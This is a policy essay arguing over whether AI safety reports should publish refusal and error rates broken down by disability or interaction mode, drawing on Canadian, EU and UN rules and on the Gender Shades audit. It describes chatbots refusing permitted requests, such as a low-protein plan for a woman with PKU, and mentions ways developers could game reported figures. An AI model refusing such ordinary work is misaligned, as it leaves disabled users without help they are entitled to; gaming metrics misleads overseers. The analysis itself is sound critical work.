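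### A fault that affects one rare condition

The two arguments differ most clearly when a fault harms only a few people. Phenylketonuria (PKU) is a rare inherited disorder that prevents the body from breaking down one of the building blocks of protein. People with a severe form may have to eat less than ten grams of ordinary protein a day and get the rest of their nutrition from a medical formula. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she has PKU and asks it to plan a day's meals with eight grams of protein, and it refuses because the diet looks like starvation. Suppose also that engineers could fix the fault by teaching the model about PKU, without changing its answers to anyone else.

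If a test contained a million harmless requests, 50 of them like hers, and the model declined 40 of the 50, the refusal rate for people with PKU would be 80%. These refusals would add 0.004 percentage points to the overall rate, and a developer that rounded to two decimal places, as Anthropic does, might never notice them.

As with the braille display, the curb-cut argument gives the developer no reason to report this figure. A supporter could reply that the refusals might have been a sign of excessive caution about diets in general, which would be a good reason to investigate, but only until the engineers found that the problem affected only people with PKU. The forum post *Not Every Accommodation is a Curb Cut Effect* argues more generally that some accommodations never become widely useful. Under the rights argument, the woman's claim remains as strong as before because it never depended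 on how many other people shared her problem.

But doctors recognize several thousand rare diseases, and if the rights argument entitled each group to a separate rate, a developer would have to publish thousands of figures, most of them based on a handful of people. A supporter could ask instead for a list of known failures. The woman would learn more from "Often refuses low-protein meal plans for people with PKU" than from a rate for disabled users in general, and a developer could publish that entry after confirming a few complaints. The developer would still have to invite such complaints and look into them.

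### Which argument wins support

Defenders of the curb-cut argument can accept that disabled people have these rights but doubt that rights persuade the people who control budgets. Disability advocates have often reasoned the same way. *Curb Cuts and Computers* (Petrick, 2019) recounts how, in the 1980s, they compared accessible computers to sidewalk ramps to challenge assumptions about who used computers. When Congress was rewriting telecommunications law in 1994, Paul Schroeder of the American Council of the Blind asked it to build "electronic curb cuts" into the information highway.

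Congress has used the argument too. The Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990 required manufacturers to build caption decoders into most new television sets, so that deaf viewers no longer had to buy expensive separate ones. According to Reid, Congress noted in the law that captions could also help hearing children learn to read and immigrants learn English. FCC Commissioner Mignon Clyburn said "everyone wins" when the agency extended captioning rules to online video in 2012.

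In the same year as the decoder law, however, Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, a civil rights law that bans discrimination, with a final Senate vote of 91 to 6. An appeal to rights can evidently win a large majority. But the law's opening findings also claim that discrimination costs the country billions of dollars, so its sponsors did not rely on rights alone. Canadian officials combined the two arguments in 2025 when they released a standard for accessible AI. In Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, the minister responsible, Patty Hajdu, calls accessibility "a right, not a privilege" and adds that inclusive technology strengthens the workforce and the country.

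The example of remote work supports the defenders' case more than Reid allows. Disabled employees had a legal right to reasonable accommodation, but they had spent years asking to work remotely, often without success. Once everyone else needed remote work, they got it within weeks. But deaf employees often had to attend video meetings without captions or interpreters, and disabled employees could no longer count on remote work when other people's needs changed.

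Campaigners usually appeal to rights and shared benefits at the same time, so these cases can't show which argument changed people's minds. A fairer test would give randomly chosen legislators or product managers one appeal or the other and compare what they agreed to fund. Without such evidence, it is plausible but unproven that appeals to shared benefits persuade better. Even if they do, a supporter of rights could mention those benefits when asking for money and still hold that the money is owed without them.

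### What the UN convention requires

The duties to be accessible, to test and to publish are separate. A company can make its app work with every screen reader without measuring how often the underlying model refuses disabled users, or it can measure this and not publish the result.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds the governments that ratify it, not companies. Canada ratified it in 2010, and the European Union is also a party. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it. Three of its articles are relevant to test results:

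- Article 2 defines discrimination on the basis of disability as any distinction, exclusion or restriction that has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. It includes the denial of reasonable accommodation, meaning necessary adjustments that do not impose a disproportionate burden.
- Article 9 obliges governments to take measures to ensure equal access to information and communications technology, among other things. They must identify and remove barriers, and ensure that private companies serving the public take accessibility into account.
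- Article 31 obliges governments to collect statistics and research data for carrying out the convention, to disaggregate them "as appropriate", and to use them to find the barriers that disabled people face. Governments must also publish the statistics in accessible forms.

The rights argument rests partly on the word "effect" in Article 2, because it covers the unequal effects of a uniform rule, such as a chatbot's refusal to read medicine labels. No one can find such effects by reading the rule, so a government that takes the definition seriously needs somebody to look at results. The article's definition of universal design also doesn't rule out assistive devices for particular groups, so a person's claim to such a device doesn't depend on whether others would use it.

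Article 31 comes closest to a duty to publish, but it applies to governments and concerns the data they need for policy. A government could decide it needs refusal rates from AI developers and pass a law to obtain them, but the article does not require it to.

### Canada's standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) contains a much more direct requirement. The committee that wrote it, chaired by Jutta Treviranus, was concerned that decisions based on statistics harm people far from the average, which it calls statistical discrimination. Clause 11.1.2 requires organizations to make AI systems perform comparably for people with disabilities and for others. Under clause 11.1.3, they "shall assess and report" performance with disaggregated results for people with disabilities.

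The standard defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation. Under Clause 11.2.3, accuracy assessments "should" include disaggregated metrics. Clause 12.2.3 makes these metrics a requirement for organizations that use a risk assessment framework to weigh a system's risks and benefits.

Clause 11.1.3 does not specify an audience, so an organization could plausibly comply by reporting to its own board or to a customer. It also does not specify a measure, so a developer could report error rates and leave out refusals, or give one figure for all disabled people.

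Other clauses do require organizations to publish information about how a system works and its potential risks before deploying it. Organizations must also keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, reported barriers and reports of inequitable treatment. A large difference in error rates is arguably a potential risk, so a strict reader could take these clauses together as a duty to publish it. But the standard is voluntary and Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it, so "shall" refers only to what an organization must do to claim that it complies.

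### The European Union's rules

European law is binding but requires less. In April 2022, the European Disability Forum's *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* criticized the draft AI Act for containing no mandatory accessibility requirements and leaving accessibility in lower-risk systems to voluntary codes of conduct. The Forum, which represents disabled people's organizations, wanted accessibility to be mandatory for every AI system. Its *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* points out that a smart home appliance can endanger a disabled person who cannot operate it, even if regulators consider the appliance low-risk.

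Lawmakers gave the Forum part of what it asked for. The EU AI Act's *Article 16* lists the duties of developers of high-risk systems, and Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, highlights the one on accessibility. These systems must comply with two earlier directives, one on public-sector websites and apps and the other known as the European Accessibility Act. The high-risk category includes systems for tasks such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because disabled people rely on it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 80* cites the UN convention and calls for universal design in all new technologies, but a recital explains a law and does not create duties by itself.

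The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and until August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Developers will then have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text of the Act's transparency section, requires instructions that give a system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". These instructions go to the organizations that deploy the system, not to the public.

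For other AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, the amended Act allows developers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but expressly does not oblige them to do so. Chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, in a form that meets accessibility requirements.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), the European Accessibility Act, applies to listed products and services such as smartphones, consumer banking and online shops, whether or not they use AI. Its criteria include use without vision, without hearing and without vocal capability. Manufacturers must keep technical documents showing that their products comply. Companies must also correct non-compliant products and services and inform the authorities, according to guidance from the Luxembourg government. Service providers must explain publicly how they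 meet the requirements, but they do not have to publish how often their services fail disabled customers.

| Rules | Duty to be accessible | Duty to test by disability | Duty to publish results by disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention | Governments must take measures to ensure access | Governments must collect data on barriers | Governments must publish their statistics |
| Canada's standard (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Must report, but to no stated audience |
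| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Bias checks from the same dates | No; group results go to deployers "when appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbots | Only for certain notices to users | No | No |
| European Accessibility Act | Yes, for listed products and services | Checks against the requirements, without comparing users' results | No |

### From equal service to published figures

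People can have a right to equal treatment without a right to see statistics about it. Britain passed its Equal Pay Act in 1970, but large employers did not have to publish their gender pay gaps until regulations were made in 2017. In the meantime, a woman who thought she earned less than a man for the same work could bring a claim. On this model, a disabled person whom a chatbot fails has a right to a remedy, such as a correction or access to a human. Canada's standard provides for both, with a complaints procedure and an option to ask for a human decision.

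A remedy is of little use to people who don't know they need one. Esha Bhandari makes this point about online discrimination in another chapter of Jones and Levendowski's *Feminist Cyberlaw* (2024). A woman who sees a job advertised for men only can complain, but she won't know to complain if a website never shows her the job. Lawsuits over discrimination in Facebook's advertising system became possible because journalists and researchers had tested it from outside.

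Unequal treatment by chatbots is similarly hard for users to detect. The woman with PKU knows that the chatbot refused her, but not whether it plans unusual diets for other people. If the model misreads the dose on the painkillers that the blind man photographs, he may never even find out, so a system that relies on complaints will miss the most dangerous failures.

The right to equal service therefore supports a duty to test, and a duty to show the results to someone other than the developer, though not necessarily to the public. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI products. Such a body, with good information, could order a repair without publishing any figures. But it can only obtain documents that exist, and the Act does not require the developer of an ordinary chatbot to test its performance by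 disability.

Where no regulator has the results, publication is the main way for disabled people to learn that they have a claim. It also lets them dispute what the developer counts as a failure, which a confidential report to a regulator would not. For both purposes, they need to know which task failed, for whom, and how often it failed for other people. The blind man could not judge from an overall refusal rate of 3% for disabled users whether to trust the dose he has just heard.

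## The argument for grouping by interaction mode instead of disability

The blind man would learn little from a 3% refusal rate for disabled users because it combines his requests with those of deaf people, wheelchair users, people with dyslexia and many others, most of whom rarely ask a chatbot to read a photograph. Supporters of grouping by interaction mode would instead report separate rates for inputs such as blind people's photographs, whatever the users' diagnoses. Most of the arguments for this come from accessibility researchers writing about fairness in AI generally, not about safety reports.

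### Diagnoses and barriers

Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) that disability is "not a simple variable with a small number of discrete values". Trewin repeats a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Impairments differ in kind and severity, change over time and occur together.

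One person with cerebral palsy, which affects muscle control, may type easily but have speech that strangers find hard to follow. Another may speak clearly but be unable to use a keyboard. A voice assistant may suit the second person and be useless to the first, so a single error rate for people with cerebral palsy would describe neither of them.

People with different diagnoses can also meet the same barrier. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main types of AI system and whom each might fail. Image recognition makes more errors on blind people's photographs, which are often blurred, badly lit or poorly framed, and people with a tremor may take similar pictures. Speech recognition has trouble with some older people, many deaf speakers and people with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow. Some websites treat an unusually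 slow response as a sign of a bot or a spammer, which could shut out people who use screen readers or switches and people with dyslexia.

Guo and colleagues cite studies for some of these problems, including those with blind people's photographs and deaf people's speech, but present others, such as the one with slow responses, as hypotheses. They also point out that fatigue and the timing of medication can change how well a person makes gestures during the day. A man with Parkinson's disease might tap at his phone after taking a dose and dictate once it wears off, so his interaction mode would change while his diagnosis stayed the same.

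The right grouping depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and Alharbi, 2023) describes how the same AI tools might be built under different definitions of disability. Under the medical model, a tool might search medical records for conditions and impairments. Under the social model, it might look for functional limitations and barriers in a person's surroundings. Under a relational model, which locates disability in people's relationships with others and with institutions, it might look for documented support needs. In a safety report, a row for cerebral palsy would show how well a system serves people with that condition. A row for atypical speech would show whether the speech input works, which is more useful to an engineer who has to repair it.

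### A normal average that hides a failure

Suppose an assistant accepts both typing and speech, and testers count its wrong answers to 100,000 requests, 10,000 of them from disabled people. All the numbers here are invented.

| Interaction mode | Disabled users: wrong answers | Other users: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing or touch | 130 of 6,500 (2%) | 900 of 45,000 (2%) |
| Screen reader | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | No requests |
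| Typical speech | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 2,700 of 45,000 (6%) |
| Atypical speech | 150 of 500 (30%) | No requests |
| **All requests** | **400 of 10,000 (4%)** | **3,600 of 90,000 (4%)** |

A developer that reported only the bottom row could conclude in good faith that the assistant served both groups equally well. The averages match because other users speak half of their requests, and speech fails more often than typing for everyone. Disabled users mostly type, which lowers their average enough to offset the failures with atypical speech. Publishing the two averages might be worse than publishing no breakdown, because readers would take them as evidence that no group had a problem.

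Sorting by diagnosis would not help much. If people with cerebral palsy sent 1,500 of these requests, 1,350 by typing and 150 in atypical speech, the assistant would get 72 wrong, or 4.8%. That is close enough to the average that a developer might not investigate.

Trewin describes a similar problem in hiring. An AI system picks 20 of 1,000 applicants for interview, and 50 of the applicants are disabled. A common test of fairness would require the shortlist to include one disabled person, since 5% of the applicants are disabled. But suppose five of the 50 take the online knowledge test with a screen reader or magnifier, the test works badly with that software, and the system treats their slow answers as a lack of skill. The system could pass the fairness test by choosing one of the other 45 while excluding all five. The shortlist alone would not reveal this, because even a fair system would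 choose at least one of those five only about one time in ten.

Trewin concludes that combined results may conceal discrimination against a subgroup, but that testing every possible subgroup is impractical and there is rarely enough data. Grouping by interaction mode reduces the problem because there are far fewer modes than diagnoses, but it doesn't remove it. For example, the 30% error rate for atypical speech could be an average of 10% for people with a mild speech impairment and 50% for people with a severe one.

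### Statistical discrimination

Accessibility Standards Canada's AI standard gives another reason to distrust averages. It uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning does to outliers, and distinguishes this from bias in the data. (Economists use the term to mean judging individuals by the average of their group.) The standard therefore holds that proportional representation, in which disabled people make up the same share of the data as of the population, cannot fix statistical discrimination.

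Suppose a website tries to detect bots by how long visitors take to fill in a form. Of every 100 people, 99 need 10 seconds and one, who uses a switch, needs 60. The website predicts the average, 10.5 seconds, for everyone and blocks anyone who differs from it by more than 20 seconds. It blocks the switch user, even though switch users make up the same share of the data as they do of visitors. Collecting a million records in the same proportions would not change the result. If engineers raised the switch users' share of the data to half, the average would be 35 seconds and the website would block everyone.

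The error comes from making one prediction for everybody. A model that accounted for the input device could expect 10 seconds from people with keyboards and 60 from people with switches, and block neither. It would need enough examples of switch use to learn the difference, so more data from switch users can help, even though including them in proportion to their numbers may not. Guo and colleagues report that the successes up to 2019 in speech recognition for deaf people came from custom models for particular users. They worried that this could create two tiers, with some people served by the general model by default and others having to train their own first.

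The committee behind the Canadian standard expected disabled people to remain outliers even in fully representative data, so clause 11.2.6 forbids organizations to subject them to AI-assisted decisions unless they understand, give informed consent and have access to equivalent alternatives. An alternative is equivalent only if it matches the AI system in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. For example, AI that monitors students on camera during exams may track eye movements, so a college that uses it must let blind students ask for a human proctor without penalty. Clause 11.4.3 requires organizations to offer alternatives to all clients and employees whom their decisions affect, so they do not have to find out who is disabled.

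Yet the same standard requires organizations to report separate results for disabled people. Disabled people differ greatly from one another, so if averages mislead about people who are far from the average, an average for disabled people should mislead too. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) similarly objects that the usual methods of measuring fairness assume people fall into neat categories, which is untrue of every group that discrimination law protects and especially of disabled people.

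The two requirements are compatible if they serve different purposes. Separate figures can show a developer that a system is failing some users, while consent and alternatives protect individuals whose experience the figures don't capture. A college could not cite a low error rate for blind students to justify withdrawing the human proctor. The standard also doesn't require a single figure for all disabled people. Clause 10.2.3 warns that AI-based accommodations may not benefit people whose "interaction modes" are missing from the training data, so grouping results by interaction mode would fit the standard's reasoning well.

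### Rows from the European accessibility standard

Developers could take the rows of their results tables from EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible information technology. Accessibility Standards Canada (2024) adopted the 2021 edition, and Canada's AI standard requires the outputs of AI systems to meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549. One clause contains 11 functional performance statements. Ten describe what a product should provide for people with different abilities, without naming a diagnosis, and the last concerns the privacy of people who use accessibility features.

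Four rows modeled on these statements might look like this:

| Row | What the European standard asks for | What an AI evaluation could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use without vision | At least one way to use the product that does not require vision | Errors on photographs taken by blind people; tasks completed with a screen reader |
| Use with limited hearing | Better audio, for instance with less background noise | How often listeners misunderstand spoken answers |
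| Use with atypical speech | At least one way to use the product without the voice | Word error rate on recordings of atypical speech |
| Use with limited movement | Alternatives to actions that need dexterity, strength or several movements at once | Tasks completed with a switch or by voice alone |

The statements cover whether a way to use the product exists, not how often it works. The gap is widest for atypical speech, because the closest statement, on people with "no or limited vocal capability", covers only whether there is an alternative to speaking. A voice assistant that misrecognized 30% of requests in atypical speech could satisfy it by adding a keyboard. The keyboard would help someone who cannot speak, but not someone with atypical speech who also has difficulty using their hands and finds speech the most practical input.

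ETSI's *TR 101 550* (2021), a report from one of the three standards bodies, explains why the statements are so broad. In 2011 the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards, proposed that all products conform to a similar list of criteria. Suppliers objected that they could not convincingly prove conformance. Experts tried to make the criteria testable, but the criteria became narrower as they became more precise. The European drafters instead rewrote them as descriptions of users' needs, in language that fits the social model of disability, and put the testable requirements in other clauses. This let them add a statement about limited cognition, although they believed no single test could cover such varied impairments.

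A safety report can use a broad category if it names the task and the measure, because it doesn't have to declare that a product passes or fails. Without those details, the results could mislead readers. Guo and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may need to understand unusual spelling from people with dyslexia and use simpler words for people with dementia. If one developer tested only the first and another tested only the second, both could publish an error rate for "limited cognition", but readers couldn't compare the rates.

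In a November 2025 draft of the next edition, ETSI calls the statements "criteria" and phrases them as requirements, but still sets no acceptable error rate. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that the final edition came out on September 2, 2026. The 2021 edition remains in force until the European Commission cites the new one in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expects on December 16.

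### When nondisabled people share the row

The European standard covers differences in ability that are "permanent, temporary or situational". Someone with a broken arm has a temporary difference, and a driver who has to keep both hands on the wheel has a situational one. Nine of the 11 statements include a note that they benefit "many more users in different situations", which is consistent with the curb-cut argument. But combining results for all these users can hide the refusal and error rates for disabled users.

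Suppose drivers make 90% of an assistant's voice-only requests and people who cannot use their hands make the other 10%. The drivers give short commands, and the assistant gets 3% of them wrong. The other users also dictate long messages and correct them by voice, and it gets 20% of their requests wrong. The table would list a 4.7% error rate for voice-only use. To avoid hiding the 20% rate, the developer would have to test with people who depend on voice control or report their results separately, which would make disability a category in the table again.

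Reid's warning about accessibility without disability applies to grouping by interaction mode. If a developer reported on "hands-free use" and never mentioned disabled people, it could improve the reported figure by making the service better for drivers. A disabled person who wanted to use the figure in a discrimination claim would also have to show how many of the users it covered were disabled. This is less of a problem for switches and screen readers, which nondisabled people seldom use.

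Separate rows can also miss people with more than one impairment. A chatbot that reads its answers aloud for people who cannot see and displays them on a screen for people who cannot hear might do well in both rows and still be unusable for a deafblind person, who needs braille or another form of touch. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that impairments do not usually occur alone, so adding more categories is not enough.

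### Disabilities that do not affect the input

A more serious objection is that many disabilities do not affect how a person uses a chatbot. The woman with PKU types like anyone else, as do most people with epilepsy, diabetes or depression. An evaluator who grouped results by interaction mode would put her requests in the row for typing. If a model refused to plan her meals, the refusal would be hidden in the average for that row.

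Other people get worse treatment only when they mention a disability. Trewin cites a 2018 field experiment in which job applications received 26% fewer positive responses when the cover letter disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, although neither was likely to affect the work. Human employers made those decisions, but Communications of the ACM also cites research in which AI systems were biased when ranking resumes that mentioned disability. Applicants in such tests disclose different information but enter it the same way, so a breakdown by interaction mode would show no difference between them.

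A report could meet much of this objection by including rows for disclosed disability as well as rows for interaction mode. Paired prompts would supply the rows for disclosed disability, and inputs from real users would supply the rows for interaction mode. Here is an invented set of results:

| Row | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, no disability mentioned | 2% | 0.2% |
| Typing, epilepsy mentioned | 2% | 6% |
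| Typing, deafness mentioned | 2% | 0.2% |
| Atypical speech, no disability mentioned | 30% | 1% |

These results would reveal two unrelated faults. The assistant mishears atypical speech, which causes many wrong answers and an occasional refusal. It also becomes too cautious when someone mentions epilepsy. Engineers would probably fix the first fault in the speech recognizer and the second in the model's training or instructions.

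The rows for disclosed disability should name the condition. If testers used equal numbers of prompts for epilepsy and deafness, the combined refusal rate would be 3.1%, which is inaccurate for both conditions. Diagnosis is the right category here because the model is responding to the name of the condition, even though a diagnosis may be a poor guide to how someone uses a system. Since testers write these prompts, no real person has to reveal a diagnosis.

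Grouping by interaction mode would still miss some people. If the woman with PKU asked for a day's meals with eight grams of protein without saying why, her request would contain no sign of a disability, but the model could still refuse because the diet looked dangerous. To find that fault, a developer would have to test requests for unusual diets.

The two sets of rows can also miss faults that occur only when a mode and a condition are combined. With ten interaction modes and ten conditions, a developer would need 20 rows to test each separately and 100 to test every pair. Adding only the most likely combinations, such as a photograph from a blind person who also mentions being blind, would be more practical.

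## The argument against a required breakdown

A table with rows for ten interaction modes, ten conditions and a few combinations would be long, and a developer would have to run a test for every row. A skeptic can agree that some of those tests are worth running and still object to requiring developers to publish the results in their safety reports. Besides raising concerns about privacy and small samples, the skeptic can argue that the figures belong in a different document, that nobody can say which groups should have their own figures, and that publishing them may achieve little.

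### What safety reports are for

Skeptics argue that a safety report should help people decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Its readers want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A chatbot that describes a blind man's photographs badly gives him poor service, but companies have accessibility reports for problems like that. Extra tables also take up readers' attention. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 is already more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, and Anthropic publishes a separate Risk Report.

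Developers don't follow this division of labor. In one Anthropic card, the chapter on over-refusal, mental health and bias follows the tests of hacking ability. Anthropic counts user wellbeing and "bias and integrity" among the subjects of its standard safety evaluations. The scope has also grown. In an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI added sets of test prompts on mental health and on emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

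The skeptic could reply that these additions have their own justifications. Mental health tests cover conversations in which somebody might die. An over-refusal rate measures how often a model's safeguards block harmless requests, and a single overall figure is enough to identify a model that refuses nearly everything.

The point about mental health is fair, but it makes the severity of the outcome the test of what belongs in a safety report. By that test, a misread dose of painkillers would belong in the report, but not a clumsy description of a sunset. The point about over-refusal is weaker. If developers publish the rate because safeguards can block harmless requests, readers have good reason to ask whose requests are blocked. A small group could have one request in seven refused even if the overall rate is 0.34%.

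Accessibility reports, by contrast, rate a product against a list of accessibility criteria. Most software companies use the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form from an American trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council. The company rates its product on each criterion as "supports", "partially supports", "does not support", "not applicable" or, for some criteria, "not evaluated". Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025) applies the template to the web version of Gemini for education. Testers worked through about 30 pages of the site with a screen reader and automated tools. They gave Gemini "partially supports" for text alternatives, for example, because an image on the quiz page had none.

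The testers found that a screen reader might not announce new content on the page where people can speak a prompt into a microphone. On the page for analyzing photos, they found that the keyboard moved through the controls in a confusing order. Neither finding shows whether Gemini can understand a speaker with cerebral palsy or read a blurred medicine label. A tester couldn't record a 30% error rate using any of the template's five ratings.

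If refusal and error rates belong in accessibility reports, somebody would have to add them. Supporters of disaggregated evaluation would have little reason to object to putting the figures there, as long as the system card referred to them. The objection about scope is strongest against measures of errors with mild consequences, such as the word error rate for dictated shopping lists. It is weak against refusals, which system cards already report, and against errors that could injure someone.

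### Which groups, and where to stop

If a law required separate rates for disabled users, older people, speakers of regional dialects, people who read poorly and people on low incomes could ask for the same. Some of them would have good evidence. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which five commercial speech recognition systems had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. It cites another in which six image classifiers recognized household objects less accurately in photographs from poorer countries and households. It also lists nine factors that affect the performance of systems that analyze faces, including hairstyle, glasses and facial expression.

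Barocas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, favor disaggregated evaluation, but their account of its tradeoffs also supports some objections to requiring it. They observe that evaluators usually pick a few groups that are already disadvantaged, because worse performance for those groups may compound existing injustice. That reason applies to poor people as much as to disabled people.

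Evaluating each additional group also costs money. Reusing an existing dataset is cheap, but it may contain few members of the group and no labels to identify them. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two widely used collections of face photographs. Data from the product reflects real use but has similar gaps. Recruiting people directly gives the best data, but Barocas and colleagues warn that perhaps only developers with extensive resources can afford it. They also cite research in which many disabled people could not record and upload speech or video samples that might have improved systems for people like them. Recruitment also places another burden on people who already have more than most, and some of them may not want the evaluation at all.

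Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 40 groups that all get the same service, and flags any group whose result would occur by chance only one time in 20. It should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and account for other factors that might explain the result. They think most well-known evaluations are exploratory.

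A developer could do both by screening the 40 groups with a small test, then collecting fresh data on those it flagged and publishing only the gaps that appeared again. With the same threshold in both rounds, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 2 to 0.1. This answers part of the skeptic's objection, since nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter most. But the developer still needs a list of groups to screen, and a small test can easily miss a gap that affects a small group.

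There are several possible rules for drawing up that list:

| Rule for choosing groups | Whom it would favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | People for whom a mistake could be dangerous, such as the blind man with the painkillers | Picks out tasks more readily than groups |
| Dependence on the system | People with no practical alternative, such as someone who can neither type nor speak clearly | The evaluator has to guess what alternatives people have |
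| Legal protection | Groups that discrimination law covers, including disabled people | Usually leaves out income and literacy, and varies by country |
| Likely size of the difference | People whose speech, writing or photographs are unlike most of the training data | The developer must measure the gap, or guess it, before choosing |

These rules can give different answers. Suppose a voice assistant gets 5% of requests wrong for most people, 8% for speakers with a strong regional accent, and 35% for people with dysarthria. Of every 100,000 requests, 20,000 come from speakers with the accent and 500 from people with dysarthria. Compared with a 5% error rate, the assistant makes 600 extra errors for the first group and 150 for the second. A developer that wanted to prevent the most errors would start with accents, while one that looked for the largest gap would start with dysarthria. A developer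 that considered dependence would also start with dysarthria, because most people with a regional accent can type instead, but some people with dysarthria cannot.

Even the size of a gap depends on whether the evaluator expresses it as a difference or a ratio. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a system fails to recognize 1% of women and 10% of nonbinary people. The difference is only nine percentage points, but nonbinary people are ten times as likely to go unrecognized. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse 0.6% of one group's requests and 0.2% of everyone else's, and get 30% of the group's spoken requests wrong against 20% of everyone else's. A rule that flagged any rate at least twice as high would catch only the gap in refusals, while a rule that flagged any difference of at least five percentage points would catch only the gap in errors.

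Legal protection is the easiest rule to apply and probably the worst one to use alone. It would require a separate rate for wheelchair users who type to a chatbot and never mention their wheelchairs, although there is little reason to expect they get different answers. Dependence and likely size are harder to judge, but they direct testing to where it might find a difference. Together they support testing some disabled people on some tasks, such as speakers with dysarthria who give voice commands. They would also include some people who aren't disabled. A supporter who relies on these rules has to accept that Black speakers whose dialect the system mishears may have an equally good claim to a separate rate.

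There can be good reasons for choosing certain categories even if no list is perfect. Barocas and colleagues mention that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires separate clinical trial results for groups based on race, gender and age. Income can also affect how patients fare, but regulators didn't have to rank every possible category before they asked for those three. AI developers make similar choices when they test seven languages and leave out thousands of others. But the FDA example has limited value to disabled people because disability isn't one of the three categories.

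### Companies named in an outside audit

A skeptic might drop both objections and still doubt that publishing the rates does any good. A developer could publish a 14% refusal rate for a group and leave the model as it is. It could also lower the rate without improving the service, by adding easy prompts to the test, counting "ask a pharmacist" as an answer, or training the model to comply whenever a prompt contains the words "I am blind". That training might also weaken refusals that protect people.

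The best evidence against the skeptic comes from face analysis. In 2017, for a study known as Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone, and found by far the most errors among women with darker skin. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

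*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three of the original companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
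|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The timing suggests that the audit mattered, as do IBM's and Microsoft's references to it when they announced their new versions. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their gaps might have been even larger then, which would mean that they also improved, without being in the audit. The study covered only five companies, and those named in the audit weren't chosen at random, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from publicity.

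This case also supports the skeptic's worry about cosmetic figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted the software's top answer every time. A chatbot developer could similarly lower its reported error rate by leaving out every question its model declined to answer.

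The auditors had not shared their photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained their software on them. The improvement may still have been narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Because those algorithms came from most of the industry, the result doesn't show that the three companies' repairs failed, but it does show that better results on one task don't guarantee better results on another. Similarly, a developer might stop its model from refusing questions about epilepsy while it still refuses questions about low-protein diets.

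### What companies report about themselves

Gender Shades was an outside audit. A required breakdown would normally come from the developer, and the record of self-reporting is much worse.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others proposed model cards, the short documents from which system cards developed, partly so that developers would report results by group. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. A keyword search for standard sections found that about 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Where developers gave results, they tended to report a single figure for the whole test set.

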